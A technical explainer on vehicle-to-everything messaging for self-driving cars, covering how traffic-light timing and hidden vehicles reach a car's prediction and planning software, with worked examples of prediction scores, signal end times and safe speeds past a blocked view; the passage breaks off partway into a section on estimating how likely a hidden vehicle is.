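# Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages for self-driving cars: sharing traffic-light states and hidden vehicles to improve prediction

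## What a self-driving car can and cannot see, and what V2X messages carry

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, is radio messaging between a vehicle and other vehicles (V2V), roadside infrastructure such as traffic signals (V2I), people carrying suitable devices, and communication networks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, a plan to speed up V2X deployment, presents the technology as a tool for reducing road deaths towards zero. A self-driving car already has cameras, lasers and radar, so V2X messages are useful mainly when they carry information those sensors cannot reliably provide.

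When a self-driving car follows a tall truck towards an intersection, the truck can hide the traffic light. Low sun behind the light can have the same effect by dazzling the camera. A building close to a corner can also hide a second car approaching on a side street while the self-driving car drives along the main road. Researchers call the vehicle whose view is at issue the ego car. The car behind the building is a hidden vehicle.

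### From sensors to a planned path

Most self-driving systems work in a sequence of steps. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues, 2025) describes these as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception software turns camera images, lidar (laser) scans and radar returns into a description of the scene, including nearby road users, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. Satellite positioning and motion sensors supply the car's location. Prediction software forecasts where the other road users will go. Planning software chooses a path that avoids their predicted positions, and control software converts that path into steering, throttle and braking.

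Some developers replace the whole chain with a single "end-to-end" neural network that maps sensor data straight to driving commands. Wang and colleagues judged that the step-by-step design was still dominant, because engineers can interpret it more easily and build safety constraints into it. A gap in the sensor data affects both designs.

Lidar and radar measure distance, shape and speed but cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so the car relies on its cameras alone for that. If a truck blocks the cameras' view of the light, the prediction software still has the surrounding vehicles in its input, but it lacks the state of the light, which governs what most of them will do next. A building that hides a vehicle on a side street blocks cameras, lidar and radar alike, since all three need a more or less clear line to the target. The hidden vehicle is then missing from the scene description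 and gets no forecast, so the planner treats the side street as empty unless its designers have allowed for unseen traffic.

A missing vehicle also makes forecasts for visible vehicles less accurate. If an oncoming driver sees the car behind the building and brakes for it, a predictor without that car in its input lacks the information to forecast the braking. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report that systems relying on a single car's sensors underestimate how much traffic is present and predict it less accurately.

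### Trajectory prediction and its scores

Trajectory prediction means forecasting the positions of other road users over the next few seconds. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the standard formulation. For each road user *i*, the model takes the past positions X<sub>i</sub> and a context C<sub>i</sub>, which may include a map, images and the movements of neighbours. From these it learns a probability distribution over the future positions Y<sub>i</sub>:

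p(Y<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub>, C<sub>i</sub>)

A driver nearing a junction may stop, turn or go straight on, so the model usually outputs several (K) candidate paths. In this notation, the blocked light removes part of C, which makes the forecast vaguer, while the building removes all of X, so the model cannot make a forecast.

Researchers test predictors on recorded traffic, where they can compare each candidate path with the one the vehicle really took. They mostly use three scores. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the distance between the true path and the best candidate, averaged over all time steps. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance at the last time step only. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate ends within a set distance of the true end point, usually 2 metres. *CAMNet* (2025), which describes a predictor that takes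 vehicles' status messages as input, uses this limit, as does Argoverse 2, a benchmark of recorded driving whose rules *LANet* (2025) follows. Tests commonly use six candidate paths.

Suppose a van in the next lane approaches the light that the truck is hiding. The light is red, and the van brakes. A predictor offers two paths, with distances measured along the lane from where the van is now:

| | Van's true position | Path A (brakes) | Path B (drives through) |
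|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 second | 9 m | 9.5 m | 10 m |
| After 2 seconds | 14 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| After 3 seconds | 16 m | 17.5 m | 30 m |
| Average error | | 1.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Final error | | 1.5 m | 14.0 m |

Path A is better, so minADE is 1.0 metre, minFDE is 1.5 metres, and the case is not a miss. If the predictor had offered only path B, the scores would be 7.0 and 14.0 metres, and the case would be a miss. If 12 out of 100 vans produced misses, the miss rate would be 12%.

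The example also shows a weakness in minADE and minFDE that is important for traffic-light data. Both scores depend only on the best path, so they would not change if the predictor, with no information about the light, gave path B a probability of 80% and path A only 20%. A planner acting on the more likely path would then expect the van to drive through. Adding the red light to the input might move nearly all the probability to path A, which would help the car on the road but leave both scores unchanged.

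Some variants account for this. Brier-minFDE, which *LANet* also reports, adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the best path. The van's score would be 2.14 with p at 20% and 1.51 with p at 90%. Scoring a single path per vehicle also works. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead averages the error over 20 predictions, because a car on the road cannot pick out the best path before the true future is known. For the van, averaging the two paths would give 4.0 and 7.75 metres.

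The standard scores have two further limits. First, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, they mostly judge each vehicle separately, by how close its predicted path is to the observed path. Some researchers therefore also count how often predicted paths collide with each other. Second, a score can cover only vehicles whose true path is in the recording. If the recording car's sensors never detected the vehicle behind the building, a predictor that ignores it loses no points.

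### Four kinds of message

SAE International, the engineering society that writes vehicle standards in the United States, and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, each define a set of V2X messages. Four kinds matter most for prediction.

In a **status message**, a vehicle broadcasts its own position, speed and heading. The American version is the basic safety message (BSM), and the European one is the cooperative awareness message (CAM). European rules call for a CAM every 100 milliseconds to 1 second, according to *Empirical Models for the Realistic Generation of Cooperative Awareness Messages* (2020). The rate rises when the vehicle's position, speed or heading changes quickly. A CAM has a mandatory part for fast-changing data and an optional part, sent less often, for slower-changing data. In the United States, the cellular radio standard requires support for up to ten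 messages a second from each sender.

A **SPaT message** (signal phase and timing) describes the traffic lights at one intersection. The signal controller, the computer that switches the lights, supplies the data, and a radio called a roadside unit typically broadcasts them ten times a second. According to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a research programme that American road agencies finance jointly, the message gives the current state of each signal group, a set of lights that change together, and the best estimate of when that state will end. It may also include the states that follow. It indicates whether the signal runs on a fixed schedule or responds to traffic. The message gives the moment of change as a clock time rather than a countdown, so a small transmission delay does not make it wrong.

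A **MAP message**, also sent from the roadside, describes the layout of the same intersection. It contains points along the centre of each lane, starting at the stop line. These points must lie within 0.2 metres of their true position, according to a Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2021) brief. The message also lists the permitted movements from each lane and the signal group that governs each movement, so a car can tell which light applies to its lane. The layout seldom changes, and a revision number lets the car skip a copy it has already processed.

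Together, the SPaT and MAP messages give the car the traffic-light state that the truck hid from its camera. A SPaT message can also include the time of the next change, whereas a camera with a clear view sees only the current colour.

A **sensor-sharing message** lists objects that the sender's own sensors have detected. The American version, the sensor data sharing message (SDSM), gives each object's type, position, velocity and dimensions. SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) allows both roadside units and vehicles with V2X radios to send it. The European collective perception message (CPM) also describes the sender and its sensors, and can include the sender's confidence in each detection and the age of the data. It can list up to 255 objects, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception*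 (2025).

CPMs go out every 100 milliseconds to 1 second. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) gives a size of 13 bytes for each object with basic information, plus headers and security data. By those figures, a message listing 20 objects takes about 400 bytes, or about 550 when it includes the full security certificate, which the sender attaches once a second. In congested traffic, many vehicles may report nearly the same objects, so a draft revision of the European standard from early 2026 gives priority to the objects that matter most. For example, a pedestrian stepping into the road would rank above a parked car.

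The type of message determines which hidden vehicles a car can learn about. Todisco and colleagues sum up the status message as "I share who and where I am" and the sensor-sharing message as "I share what I see". A status message reveals only a vehicle that has a radio. If one car in ten has one, nine in ten of the cars behind buildings stay hidden, however good the ego car's receiver is. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that status messages work only if most, if not all, vehicles are connected. A sensor-sharing message can also reveal pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles without radios, but only those that a sender can see. One roadside camera overlooking the side street could cover every car that uses it.

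The receiving car has to merge the incoming list with its own detections. As *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026) describes, the car matches objects by position, time and confidence so that a vehicle both cars can see does not appear twice. The hidden vehicle then becomes one more entry in the predictor's input. Other messages cover roadworks and accidents, pedestrians who carry a device, and planned manoeuvres. A shared plan is especially valuable to a predictor because, as Wang and colleagues note, the receiving car can treat it as a high-confidence forecast. Todisco and colleagues place the exchange of plans in a later phase of deployment, after sensor sharing.

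### Two radios

Two kinds of radio carry these messages, both in a band near 5.9 gigahertz. The older one, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), adapts Wi-Fi to moving vehicles under a standard that IEEE ratified in 2010. Each DSRC radio listens for a free channel before it transmits. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile phone networks. Its radios can send directly to one another without a phone network, in which case the vehicles choose their own transmission slots, or through the network where there is coverage. Wang and colleagues describe DSRC as more prone to lost and late messages in dense traffic, and C-V2X as steadier but more complex. The United States and China have opted for C-V2X, while carmakers have sold more than 2 million vehicles in Europe with the Wi-Fi-based radio. The choice of radio does not change what a message contains.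 SAE International has published requirements for sending the same BSM over DSRC (2016) and over C-V2X (2025), and 3GPP treats the message as data to transport.

### Raw data, features or objects

Sensor-sharing messages carry finished detections, but vehicles could instead share data from an earlier stage of perception. In raw sharing, or early fusion, a vehicle sends its sensor data, usually a lidar scan, and the receiver runs detection on the combined scans. In feature sharing, or intermediate fusion, the sender's neural network partly processes the data and transmits a compressed internal representation, which the receiver's network merges with its own. In object sharing, or late fusion, the sender completes the detection and transmits only a list of detected objects.

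Sharing raw sensor data keeps the most information, and *SGCP* (2026), a paper on organising such exchanges between vehicles, reports that it gives the highest accuracy. However, it needs more than 100 megabits per second on each link, while object sharing typically needs less than 10. That is too much for the original DSRC standard, which offers between 3 and 27 megabits per second on a channel that all nearby vehicles share.

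Feature sharing is meant to be the compromise, but the amount of data it sends varies widely. At five frames a second, *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) reports a peak load of 200,000 kilobytes per second for one feature-sharing system, M³CAD. That is 1.6 gigabits per second, far above *SGCP*'s threshold for raw sharing. Another system, UniV2X, peaked at 4,693 kilobytes per second, still too much for an original DSRC channel. Sending only each object's position, velocity and size cut the peak to below 141 kilobytes per second and the average to about 3, close to the 4 kilobytes per second that ten 20-object CPMs would need.

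Compatibility is the other obstacle. Feature sharing assumes that every car runs the same feature-extracting network, according to *SimBEV2X* (2026), a paper on a simulated dataset for this research. Accuracy drops sharply when the networks differ, as they are likely to between competing manufacturers. Researchers have built translation layers between networks, but object sharing avoids the problem because a list of objects means the same thing whatever software produced it. Boban and colleagues note that current V2X standards use object sharing.

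With object sharing, a receiver cannot use the sender's messages to find a pedestrian whom the sender's software missed, because the sender does not transmit the sensor data that might have shown the pedestrian. Object sharing is also very sensitive to errors in the sender's estimate of its own position and heading. If the heading is off by one degree, an object 50 metres away shifts sideways by almost 0.9 metres on the receiver's map, enough to put a car near the edge of its lane into the next one. A system can also switch between levels. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a roadside unit that shares features for areas such as crosswalks when it has spare bandwidth, and falls back to lists of tracked objects at peak congestion.

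## How a traffic-light state reaches a car that cannot see the light

A self-driving car behind a tall truck can learn the colour of the light ahead in three ways. The signal controller, the computer that switches the lights, can broadcast it, another vehicle with a clear view can report it, or the car can infer it from how nearby traffic moves. The broadcast usually also includes some information about when the light will change. The other two methods are less direct but could work at intersections that have no radio.

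The car also has to know which movement the colour governs, however it learns the colour. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) used a stored map that recorded what each lamp controls. The map also held each lamp's three-dimensional position, so the software could search the right part of the camera image. A car that receives the colour by radio uses the MAP message to match it to a movement.

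### Finding the right lane and the right signal

The matching takes five steps:

1. The car receives the MAP message and stores the centre line of every lane.
2. It calculates its own position from satellite signals. The Connected Intersections Program's *Signal Phase and Timing (SPaT) Message*, a brief for American road agencies, calls for the roadside to broadcast position corrections along with SPaT and MAP, because raw satellite positions are often too coarse for this.
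3. It compares its position with the centre lines and picks the lane it is in.
4. From the movements that the MAP message lists for that lane, it picks the one that fits its route, such as straight on or left, and notes the signal group.
5. It looks up that group in the latest SPaT message and reads the current state and the end times.

The same lookup works for every other lane, so a predictor can attach a light state to each vehicle it tracks, including those on the cross street, where the traffic lights face away from the ego car.

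The third step is the weak point because the car can place itself in the wrong lane. Suppose it is waiting at a red arrow in a left-turn lane, next to a through lane with a green light. Lanes are roughly 3.5 metres wide, so a sideways error of about 2 metres puts the car in the through lane on its own map, and it then uses the green signal instead of its red arrow. The car can't detect this mistake from its heading, since both lanes point the same way, but it can detect it from the lane markings if its cameras can still see them.

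The map can also be wrong. The Connected Intersections Program's *Utah Department of Transportation Test Results* (2022) covers field tests at six intersections in Park City, with totals for 15 intersections in Utah, Ohio and Georgia. The testers parked and drove near each intersection with a radio receiver, and filmed the lamp and a tablet showing the decoded messages in the same shot to compare them. The colours in the Utah messages closely matched the lamps, but the link between colour and movement was less reliable. At one intersection the MAP message tied a movement to the wrong signal group, and the SPaT message left out a right-turn arrow.

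Left turns caused a more general problem. At some signals, a left-turning driver first gets a green arrow while oncoming traffic has a red light, and then a plain green, when the driver must give way. Two separate parts of the controller's programme produce these states, and the Utah messages did not combine them. The messages also labelled every green, including arrows, as one where the driver must give way. A car receiving such a message cannot tell from the label whether oncoming vehicles have to stop, which is information it could use to predict their movements.

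The lamp and the message can also disagree because they reach the car by different paths. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2022) warns that drivers may notice a gap between the two. Of the 15 intersections in the field tests, 12 fully met the guide's limit on SPaT delay and three met it partly. A car that has both a camera view and a message should expect brief conflicts around each change, and the safe rule is to obey the more restrictive of the two.

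A SPaT message has fields for reporting that the signal has switched to emergency flashing, or that an approaching fire engine has overridden the normal sequence. The testers had no data to check these fields and expected every site to fail that part of the guide. For now, a normal-looking message does not guarantee that the signal is working normally.

Several developers have proposed using the broadcast as a backup for the camera. IPIQ, a patent database, lists a 2023 patent for a driving guide system that uses data from the signal controller when its camera cannot recognise the light. The City of Fremont's *Automated and Connected Vehicle Infrastructure Cooperation for Safety* (2019), a grant application with Tesla and Volvo as partners, proposed sending SPaT data to automated vehicles over the ordinary mobile network at up to 28 intersections. The vehicles would have continuously compared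 the data with what their sensors detected. The application contains no results. Li, Ou and colleagues tested a broader use of the data in simulation at Ford's Chinese subsidiary, described in *An Autonomous Driving Model Integrated with BEV-V2X Perception* (2023). They combined lanes, light states, countdowns and other vehicles' status messages into a single overhead view, which the car used to plan its path through an intersection.

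### Earliest, latest and likely end times

A SPaT message can describe the timing of a light with six values. Mathew, Li and Bullock (2019), in *Signalized Corridor*, list them from the American message standard. Ibrahim, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages*, filled them in for a side street in Montgomery County, Maryland, at the moment its phase began (a phase is one movement's turn in the signal cycle):

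| Value | Meaning | Maryland example |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | When the phase begins | 0 s |
| Earliest end | The phase will not end before this | 35 s |
| Latest end | The phase will not last beyond this | 45.5 s |
| Likely end | Best estimate of the end | 38.1 s |
| Confidence | Probability attached to the estimate | 80% that it lasts at least 35 s |
| Next time | When the phase will next begin | 120 s |

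The standard requires only the earliest end time. The confidence value runs from 0, meaning 21%, to 15, meaning 100%. Mathew and colleagues point out that the standard does not specify whether this value refers to the end of the current state or the beginning of the next, and one can be easier to predict than the other.

A fixed-time signal changes on a set schedule, so the earliest and latest end times are the same and the countdown is exact. At an actuated signal, the end of a green depends on vehicles registered by detectors in or above the road. After a minimum time, each new arrival extends the green by a few seconds, up to a maximum. If no vehicle arrives within a set gap, the green ends early, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calls a "gap out". Because the end time depends on vehicles that have not yet reached the detector, the controller can give only a range.

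In examples from Mathew and colleagues, a fixed-time signal and an actuated signal were both green from second 37 to second 58 of every cycle. The fixed-time green always began and ended at those times. The actuated green, which was coordinated with neighbouring signals, could begin up to 20 seconds earlier if the side street ran out of traffic, and end up to 27 seconds later if nobody on the side street was waiting.

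A sample message from Mobilidata, a Flemish road-data programme, has an even wider range. Its end times are in tenths of a second from the start of the hour. The message is timestamped 566.95 seconds into the hour, with the likely end at 569.0 seconds and the latest end at 621.3. The green would therefore probably end in about 2 seconds but could last up to 54. The earliest-end field contains 36001, the code for an unknown value.

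The range between the earliest and latest times a phase could end should narrow as the phase runs. Under the American guide, the earliest end may move later but never earlier, and the latest end may move earlier but never later. When the two are equal, the time of the change is certain. The Utah testers recorded messages that broke both rules. Some messages also lacked a latest end, and no site in the three states included the signal state that would come next. Sample records in the Open Data Network's *Tampa CV Pilot Signal Phasing and Timing (SPaT) Sample* carry only the earliest end, which guarantees a minimum remaining green but sets no limit on how long a red will last.

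### A green with a firm end and a green with a range

Consider a car 60 metres from the stop line, travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). It needs 5 seconds to arrive.

If the signal is fixed-time and the green ends in exactly 8 seconds, the car can hold its speed and cross the line 3 seconds before the green ends. A predictor can also expect a van alongside to drive through, unless something else slows it.

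If the signal is actuated and the green will end between 3 and 20 seconds from now, the car may or may not arrive on green. After 3 seconds it will have travelled 36 metres and will be 24 metres from the line. If the light turns yellow then, stopping requires a deceleration of 12² / (2 × 24) = 3 metres per second squared, or 4 if the car needs half a second to react. That is firm braking but not an emergency stop. If the yellow lasts 4 seconds, the red will begin after 7 seconds at the earliest, so a car that kept going would cross the line during the yellow.

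If every end time in the range were equally likely, the chance of the green ending before the car arrives would be 2 in 17, or about 12%. Real end times cluster, so the likely end time and its confidence are useful. The planner must keep the car able to stop until a newer message moves the earliest end time past the car's arrival. The forecast for the van also needs both a braking path and a driving-through path, and the timing data can only help estimate how likely each one is.

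### How accurate the predicted times are

Ibrahim and colleagues had 36,000 signal cycles from the Maryland intersection, recorded in September and October 2016. Their method uses the history of the phase and one live fact, the time it has already lasted. If *d* is the total duration of the phase and *t* the time elapsed, the estimate of the time remaining is:

r(t) = E[d | d > t] − t

The predicted time left in a phase that has already lasted *t* is the average duration of all past phases that lasted longer than *t*, minus *t*. The average error was between 0.5 and 3 seconds for a phase averaging 38 seconds, and it generally shrank as the phase went on. Errors were larger at a second intersection with more variable phases. Two weeks, two months and four months of data gave similar errors there, because traffic patterns shift over time.

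The formula can make a countdown go up. The phase for the Maryland side street lasted at least about 36 seconds so that pedestrians could cross, and each further vehicle added 5 seconds. At the start, the expected duration was 38.1 seconds. If the phase was still running after the minimum, it had evidently been extended, so the expected duration rose to 41.1 seconds and the time remaining jumped by about 2.5 seconds. A planner that treats the first countdown it receives as fixed will be wrong in such cases, even though the prediction method is working correctly.

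The best single estimate of when a phase will end also depends on how the car will use it. Overestimating how long a green will last can force hard braking, while underestimating it only causes delay. Ibrahim and colleagues show that if the penalty per second is *c₁* for an underestimate and *c₂* for an overestimate, the best estimate is the time by which a share *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂*) of phases have ended. If the penalty for overestimating is nine times as large, the car should plan on a time that 90% of greens outlast. A car waiting at the red on the other street would need a different estimate of the same moment, so they suggest that intersections broadcast more than one.

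How predictable a signal is depends as much on its location as on the prediction method. Mathew and colleagues studied six intersections along 4 miles of highway in West Lafayette, Indiana. In the morning peak, the yellow at River Road began within 10 seconds of the end of the guaranteed green. At Airport Road, where students often press the button for a long pedestrian crossing, it could begin 20 seconds or more after that point. At one sample signal with this kind of crossing, the probability of green never exceeded 92% at any point in the cycle, so its history could not be used to guarantee a green.

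In *Intersection with Highly Adaptive Traffic Lights Can Still Be Suitable for C-ITS*, Otto, Partzsch and Klöppel-Gersdorf (2025) analysed signal records from Hamburg, where controllers adapt heavily to traffic. At an intersection with 36 signal groups, seven other groups always turned green at the same moment as the one they examined, and many more pairs kept a fixed interval. They rated an interval as well predictable if it varied by up to 3 seconds, moderately predictable up to 7, and poorly predictable beyond that. Most groups had a fixed interval to at least one other group, so once one light changes, a forecast for the next can be firm, but the first change in such a chain remains uncertain. They measured how regular the intervals were, not the errors of a working forecast, and they caution that their conclusions rest on a single city, whose signals follow typical German and European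 planning principles.

### A reading from another vehicle's camera

A vehicle at the front of the queue can see the light that the truck hides, and it could report the colour by radio or through its manufacturer's servers. The closest documented system is SignalGuru, which Koukoumidis, Peh and Martonosi presented in 2011 and Ibrahim and colleagues review. It used cooperating drivers' smartphones to detect the lights, predict their schedules and give speed advice. The phones missed the signal or mistook another object for it in 7.8% of cases in one test scenario and 12.4% in another.

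Patents also describe a car that receives the states of signals other vehicles have recently observed and uses their known relationship to the signal ahead to infer that signal's state. *How to Identify Traffic Signals*, a survey of patents in the newsletter Elements, lists one from the robotaxi company Waymo on estimating a signal's state from a different signal. A patent does not show that a company uses the method, and no robotaxi operator appears to have reported that its cars share camera readings of traffic lights with one another on public roads. The standard sensor-sharing messages list detected objects and are not designed for sharing these readings.

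A camera report by itself contains only the light's colour. At a fixed-time signal with a known schedule, one observed colour change is enough to calculate a countdown. This doesn't work at an actuated signal, where SignalGuru's best prediction, based on the five previous phases, was only slightly better than assuming that the next phase would last as long as the last one.

The report may be wrong because the sender's software misread the colour. The sender may report the lamp for its own lane without making clear which movement the lamp controls. The receiver then has to solve the lane-matching problem again, with less information than a MAP message provides. The sender may also be lying, which a later section covers. The most predictable failure is that the report is out of date.

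### How long a report stays useful

Suppose a camera saw a green light *t* seconds ago, and the yellow lasts *Y* seconds. Even if the light turned yellow immediately after the camera saw it, it could not turn red until *Y* seconds after the sighting. So if *t* is less than *Y*, the light is still green or yellow. At the Maryland intersection, where the yellow lasts 4 seconds, a light seen green 3 seconds ago cannot be red yet, but one seen green 6 seconds ago may have been red for up to 2 seconds.

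The argument depends on a yellow of fixed length always following green. The Utah testers found this pattern in the messages they recorded, but a signal that switches to emergency flashing could break it. The argument also depends on the camera distinguishing green from yellow. If the light was already 2 seconds into its yellow when the software classified it as green, the guarantee lasts 2 seconds instead of 4.

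Even if a report guarantees that the light is not red now, the light may turn red before the car arrives. At speed *v*, the car can be sure of reaching the line before red only if it is within v × (Y − t) metres. At 12 metres per second, that is 48 metres for a brand-new report and 12 metres for one that is 3 seconds old, so even a brand-new camera report cannot guarantee that the car 60 metres away will arrive before red. A SPaT message stays useful for longer because its end times are clock times. The earliest end time still holds when the message is 3 seconds old, provided the controller never moves it earlier. Each message also carries a counter, so a receiver can detect missed messages from gaps in the sequence.

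If a report of a red light is old, the light may have turned green since, and a car that still treats it as red will slow down or stop unnecessarily. This delays the car and may surprise a driver behind it, but it does not send the car into crossing traffic.

Assuming that an old red is still red is cautious only for the light that governs the ego car. If the old red belongs to oncoming traffic turning left, a predictor that relies on it will forecast that those vehicles will stay behind their line, when they may already have a green arrow. An old red for other vehicles can therefore be dangerous, and the software should lower its confidence in that red over time.

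### Inferring the colour from other traffic

A car can also work out the light's state from sensor data it already has. If cars in the next lane are driving into the intersection, their light is probably green, and if cross traffic is flowing, the car's own light is probably red. *Traffic Light Status Detection Using Movement Patterns of Vehicles* (Campbell, 2016) explores this approach because blocked views and poor lighting can keep cameras from reading the light. *Traffic Light Estimation* (Pendleton and Vijayalingam, 2020) is a patent application for a version that uses range sensors.

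*Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Parr, Khatri and colleagues, 2021) presents and tests a method that estimates the state of a traffic light from the movement of nearby vehicles. The method assigns a probability to each combination of lights on the ego car's road and the cross street, with zero for combinations such as green on both. It describes each nearby vehicle by its position (waiting, turning or driving straight) and speed. A simple driver model, which assumes that people mostly obey signals, gives the probability of each movement under each combination, and the software updates its estimate as vehicles move. The method ignores vehicles held up by something other than the light, such as a pedestrian.

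They tested it on 21 recorded scenes at four-way intersections and removed camera readings of the light artificially. The comparison method smooths the camera readings over time but ignores other traffic. The table gives the share of moments with the correct colour when the readings are missing from the start of the scene:

| Share of camera readings removed | Using other traffic | Camera readings only |
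|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| 40% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 74.0% | Always predicts red |

An accuracy of 74% with no view of the light is better than having no estimate, but the car is still wrong about a quarter of the time. The score also counts a false green the same as a false red, although a false green is far more dangerous. The estimate lags because it depends on other drivers reacting to the light. In a scene where sun glare hid the light for 9 seconds, the light turned green at 2 seconds, the first human driver reacted at 4, and the estimate changed some time after that. The method cannot work on an empty road.

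Inferring a light's state from vehicle motion also produces errors when drivers do not follow the light exactly. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the nuPlan benchmark of recorded driving, describes labelling the lights in its recordings this way. The method recovered 5.2 times as many light states as a standard camera detector, but drivers who crossed just after the light turned red could make it look green. The labels also merge yellow with green, since vehicles may move under both. Such estimates cannot support the staleness argument above, because a "green" may already be yellow.

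If the software infers a red light because the van in the next lane is braking, the inferred light adds nothing to the forecast for that van. It helps only in predicting other vehicles, such as one approaching behind the van.

Movement data can supply timing too, if there is enough of it. *Traffic Signal Phase and Timing Estimation with Large-Scale Floating Car Data* (Liao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates timing for more than two million signals in mainland China. It collects each participating car's position every 3 seconds and notes when stopped cars start moving near an intersection. It then pools a month of data, keeping weekdays and weekends separate, and searches for the cycle length at which the start times line up best. The system estimates the length of the red from how long cars wait. Most cars wait for only part of a red, and a few stay stopped longer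 because they park or start late, so the sorted waiting times bend sharply near the true duration.

In road tests at 10,000 randomly chosen intersections, the estimated cycle length was within 5 seconds of the truth in 82.7% of cases and the estimated phase in 76.4%. Within 3 seconds, the figures were 73.4% and 69.6%. Pooling assumes that a signal keeps the same cycle length from one weekday to the next, so the method suits fixed or nearly fixed schedules and averages away the extensions that an actuated signal makes for individual vehicles. Its errors are tolerable for a navigation display that gives a driver a rough waiting time. They are too large for deciding whether to cross, since 5 seconds is longer than a 4-second yellow and as long as the car 60 metres away takes to reach the intersection.

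## Calculating what a hidden vehicle costs and what a message saves

Traffic-light messages do not reveal a vehicle hidden behind a building, so the planner has to choose a speed without a forecast of that vehicle's motion. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) reject the two simplest policies: treating hidden space as empty, which is unsafe, and treating every hidden spot as occupied, which makes the car needlessly slow.

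### Assuming a vehicle just out of sight

The worst-case method, also known as set-based prediction, assumes that a vehicle may be just beyond the edge of the ego car's view, moving as fast as a driver plausibly would. Researchers call this imagined vehicle a phantom. The ego car may proceed only while it could still avoid a collision if the phantom were real.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes one way to account for hidden vehicles. The software finds every place where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane on its map. It discards lanes that cannot bring a vehicle into the car's path and lanes whose traffic must give way to the car. At each remaining place, it adds one phantom vehicle whose speed could be anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit. It then calculates all the road the phantom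 could occupy over the next 2.25 seconds, the time the car needs to brake from 9 metres per second to a stop.

Each new plan follows the intended path for a tenth of a second, then switches to a fallback, such as braking to a stop. If the whole plan stays clear of everywhere the phantoms could be, the car drives the first part and the planner checks a new plan. Otherwise the planner tries slower plans, and if none passes, the car carries out the fallback verified in the previous step. This gives the car a safe option at every step, provided that its sensors detect everything in view and other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

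In a simulated T-junction, a container hid the main road until the self-driving car was about 2 metres from it. A planner that ignored hidden traffic braked too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. The worst-case planner stopped in time when a vehicle appeared. When there was no vehicle, it slowed to about 2.4 metres per second and could then continue.

The car can rule out some phantom vehicles by remembering what it saw earlier. If a stretch of road was empty a moment ago, a vehicle can be there now only if it has had time to arrive from somewhere hidden. When Tan and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight recorded traffic scenes, extending the car's memory from one past frame to 20 removed about 18% of the phantom vehicles.

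The planner also has to slow down at the right time. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. One planner ignored the crest and relied on a separate safety check, which triggered emergency braking whether or not anything was there. On an empty road, the car then sped up until the check intervened again. A planner that anticipated the shrinking view slowed early and could still stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest.

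### How fast a blocked view lets the car go

In this example, the ego car is approaching a cross street where traffic has right of way and moves at 14 metres per second (50 km/h). The ego car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A building hides all but a short stretch of the cross street. For simplicity, both vehicles are points and the visible stretch has a fixed length.

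At speed *v*, the ego car needs this distance to stop:

d = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 4)

At 10 metres per second, that is 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres, so the car can still stop if it is at least that far from the cross street. If it drives on from 17.5 metres away, it arrives 1.75 seconds later, and in that time cross traffic covers 14 × 1.75 = 24.5 metres. The car must therefore see 24.5 metres of empty cross street before driving on. A vehicle further away will arrive after the car has gone, but if the view is shorter, a vehicle on a collision course could be hidden.

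The same reasoning gives the view *L* that the car needs at any speed:

L = 14 × d / v = 14 × (0.5 + v / 8) = 7 + 1.75v

Solving for speed gives v = (L − 7) / 1.75. If the car sees only 12 metres, it must slow to 5 / 1.75, or about 2.9 metres per second.

| Visible stretch of cross street | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 12 m | 2.9 m/s |
| 16 m | 5.1 m/s |
| 20 m | 7.4 m/s |
| 24.5 m | 10.0 m/s |

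Each extra metre of view raises the safe speed by about 0.57 metres per second. With less than 7 metres of view, no speed is safe, because cross traffic covers 7 metres during the ego car's reaction time. The car then has to stop and edge forward until it can see more.

Slowing to 2.9 metres per second and returning to 10 adds about 2.5 seconds to the trip if the car speeds up at 2 metres per second squared. A car with a worst-case planner loses this time at every such corner, even when the cross street is empty.

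The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If cross traffic may exceed the limit by 10%, as Orzechowski and colleagues allow, the safe speed with a 12-metre view falls from 2.9 to 2.2 metres per second. Vehicle length makes a larger difference. At 2.9 metres per second, a 4.5-metre car takes 1.6 seconds to move its own length. Cross traffic covers 22 metres in that time, so the car could not safely cross at that speed with a 12-metre view. But a car's view usually widens as it nears the corner, so it may not need to hold the low speed for long.

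### Estimating how likely a hidden vehicle is

The probabilistic alternative is to estimate how likely a hidden vehicle is and weigh the risk of a crash against the delay. Suppose the designers count one crash as being as bad as 100,000 delays of 2.5 seconds. The car should then keep its speed only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 100,000.

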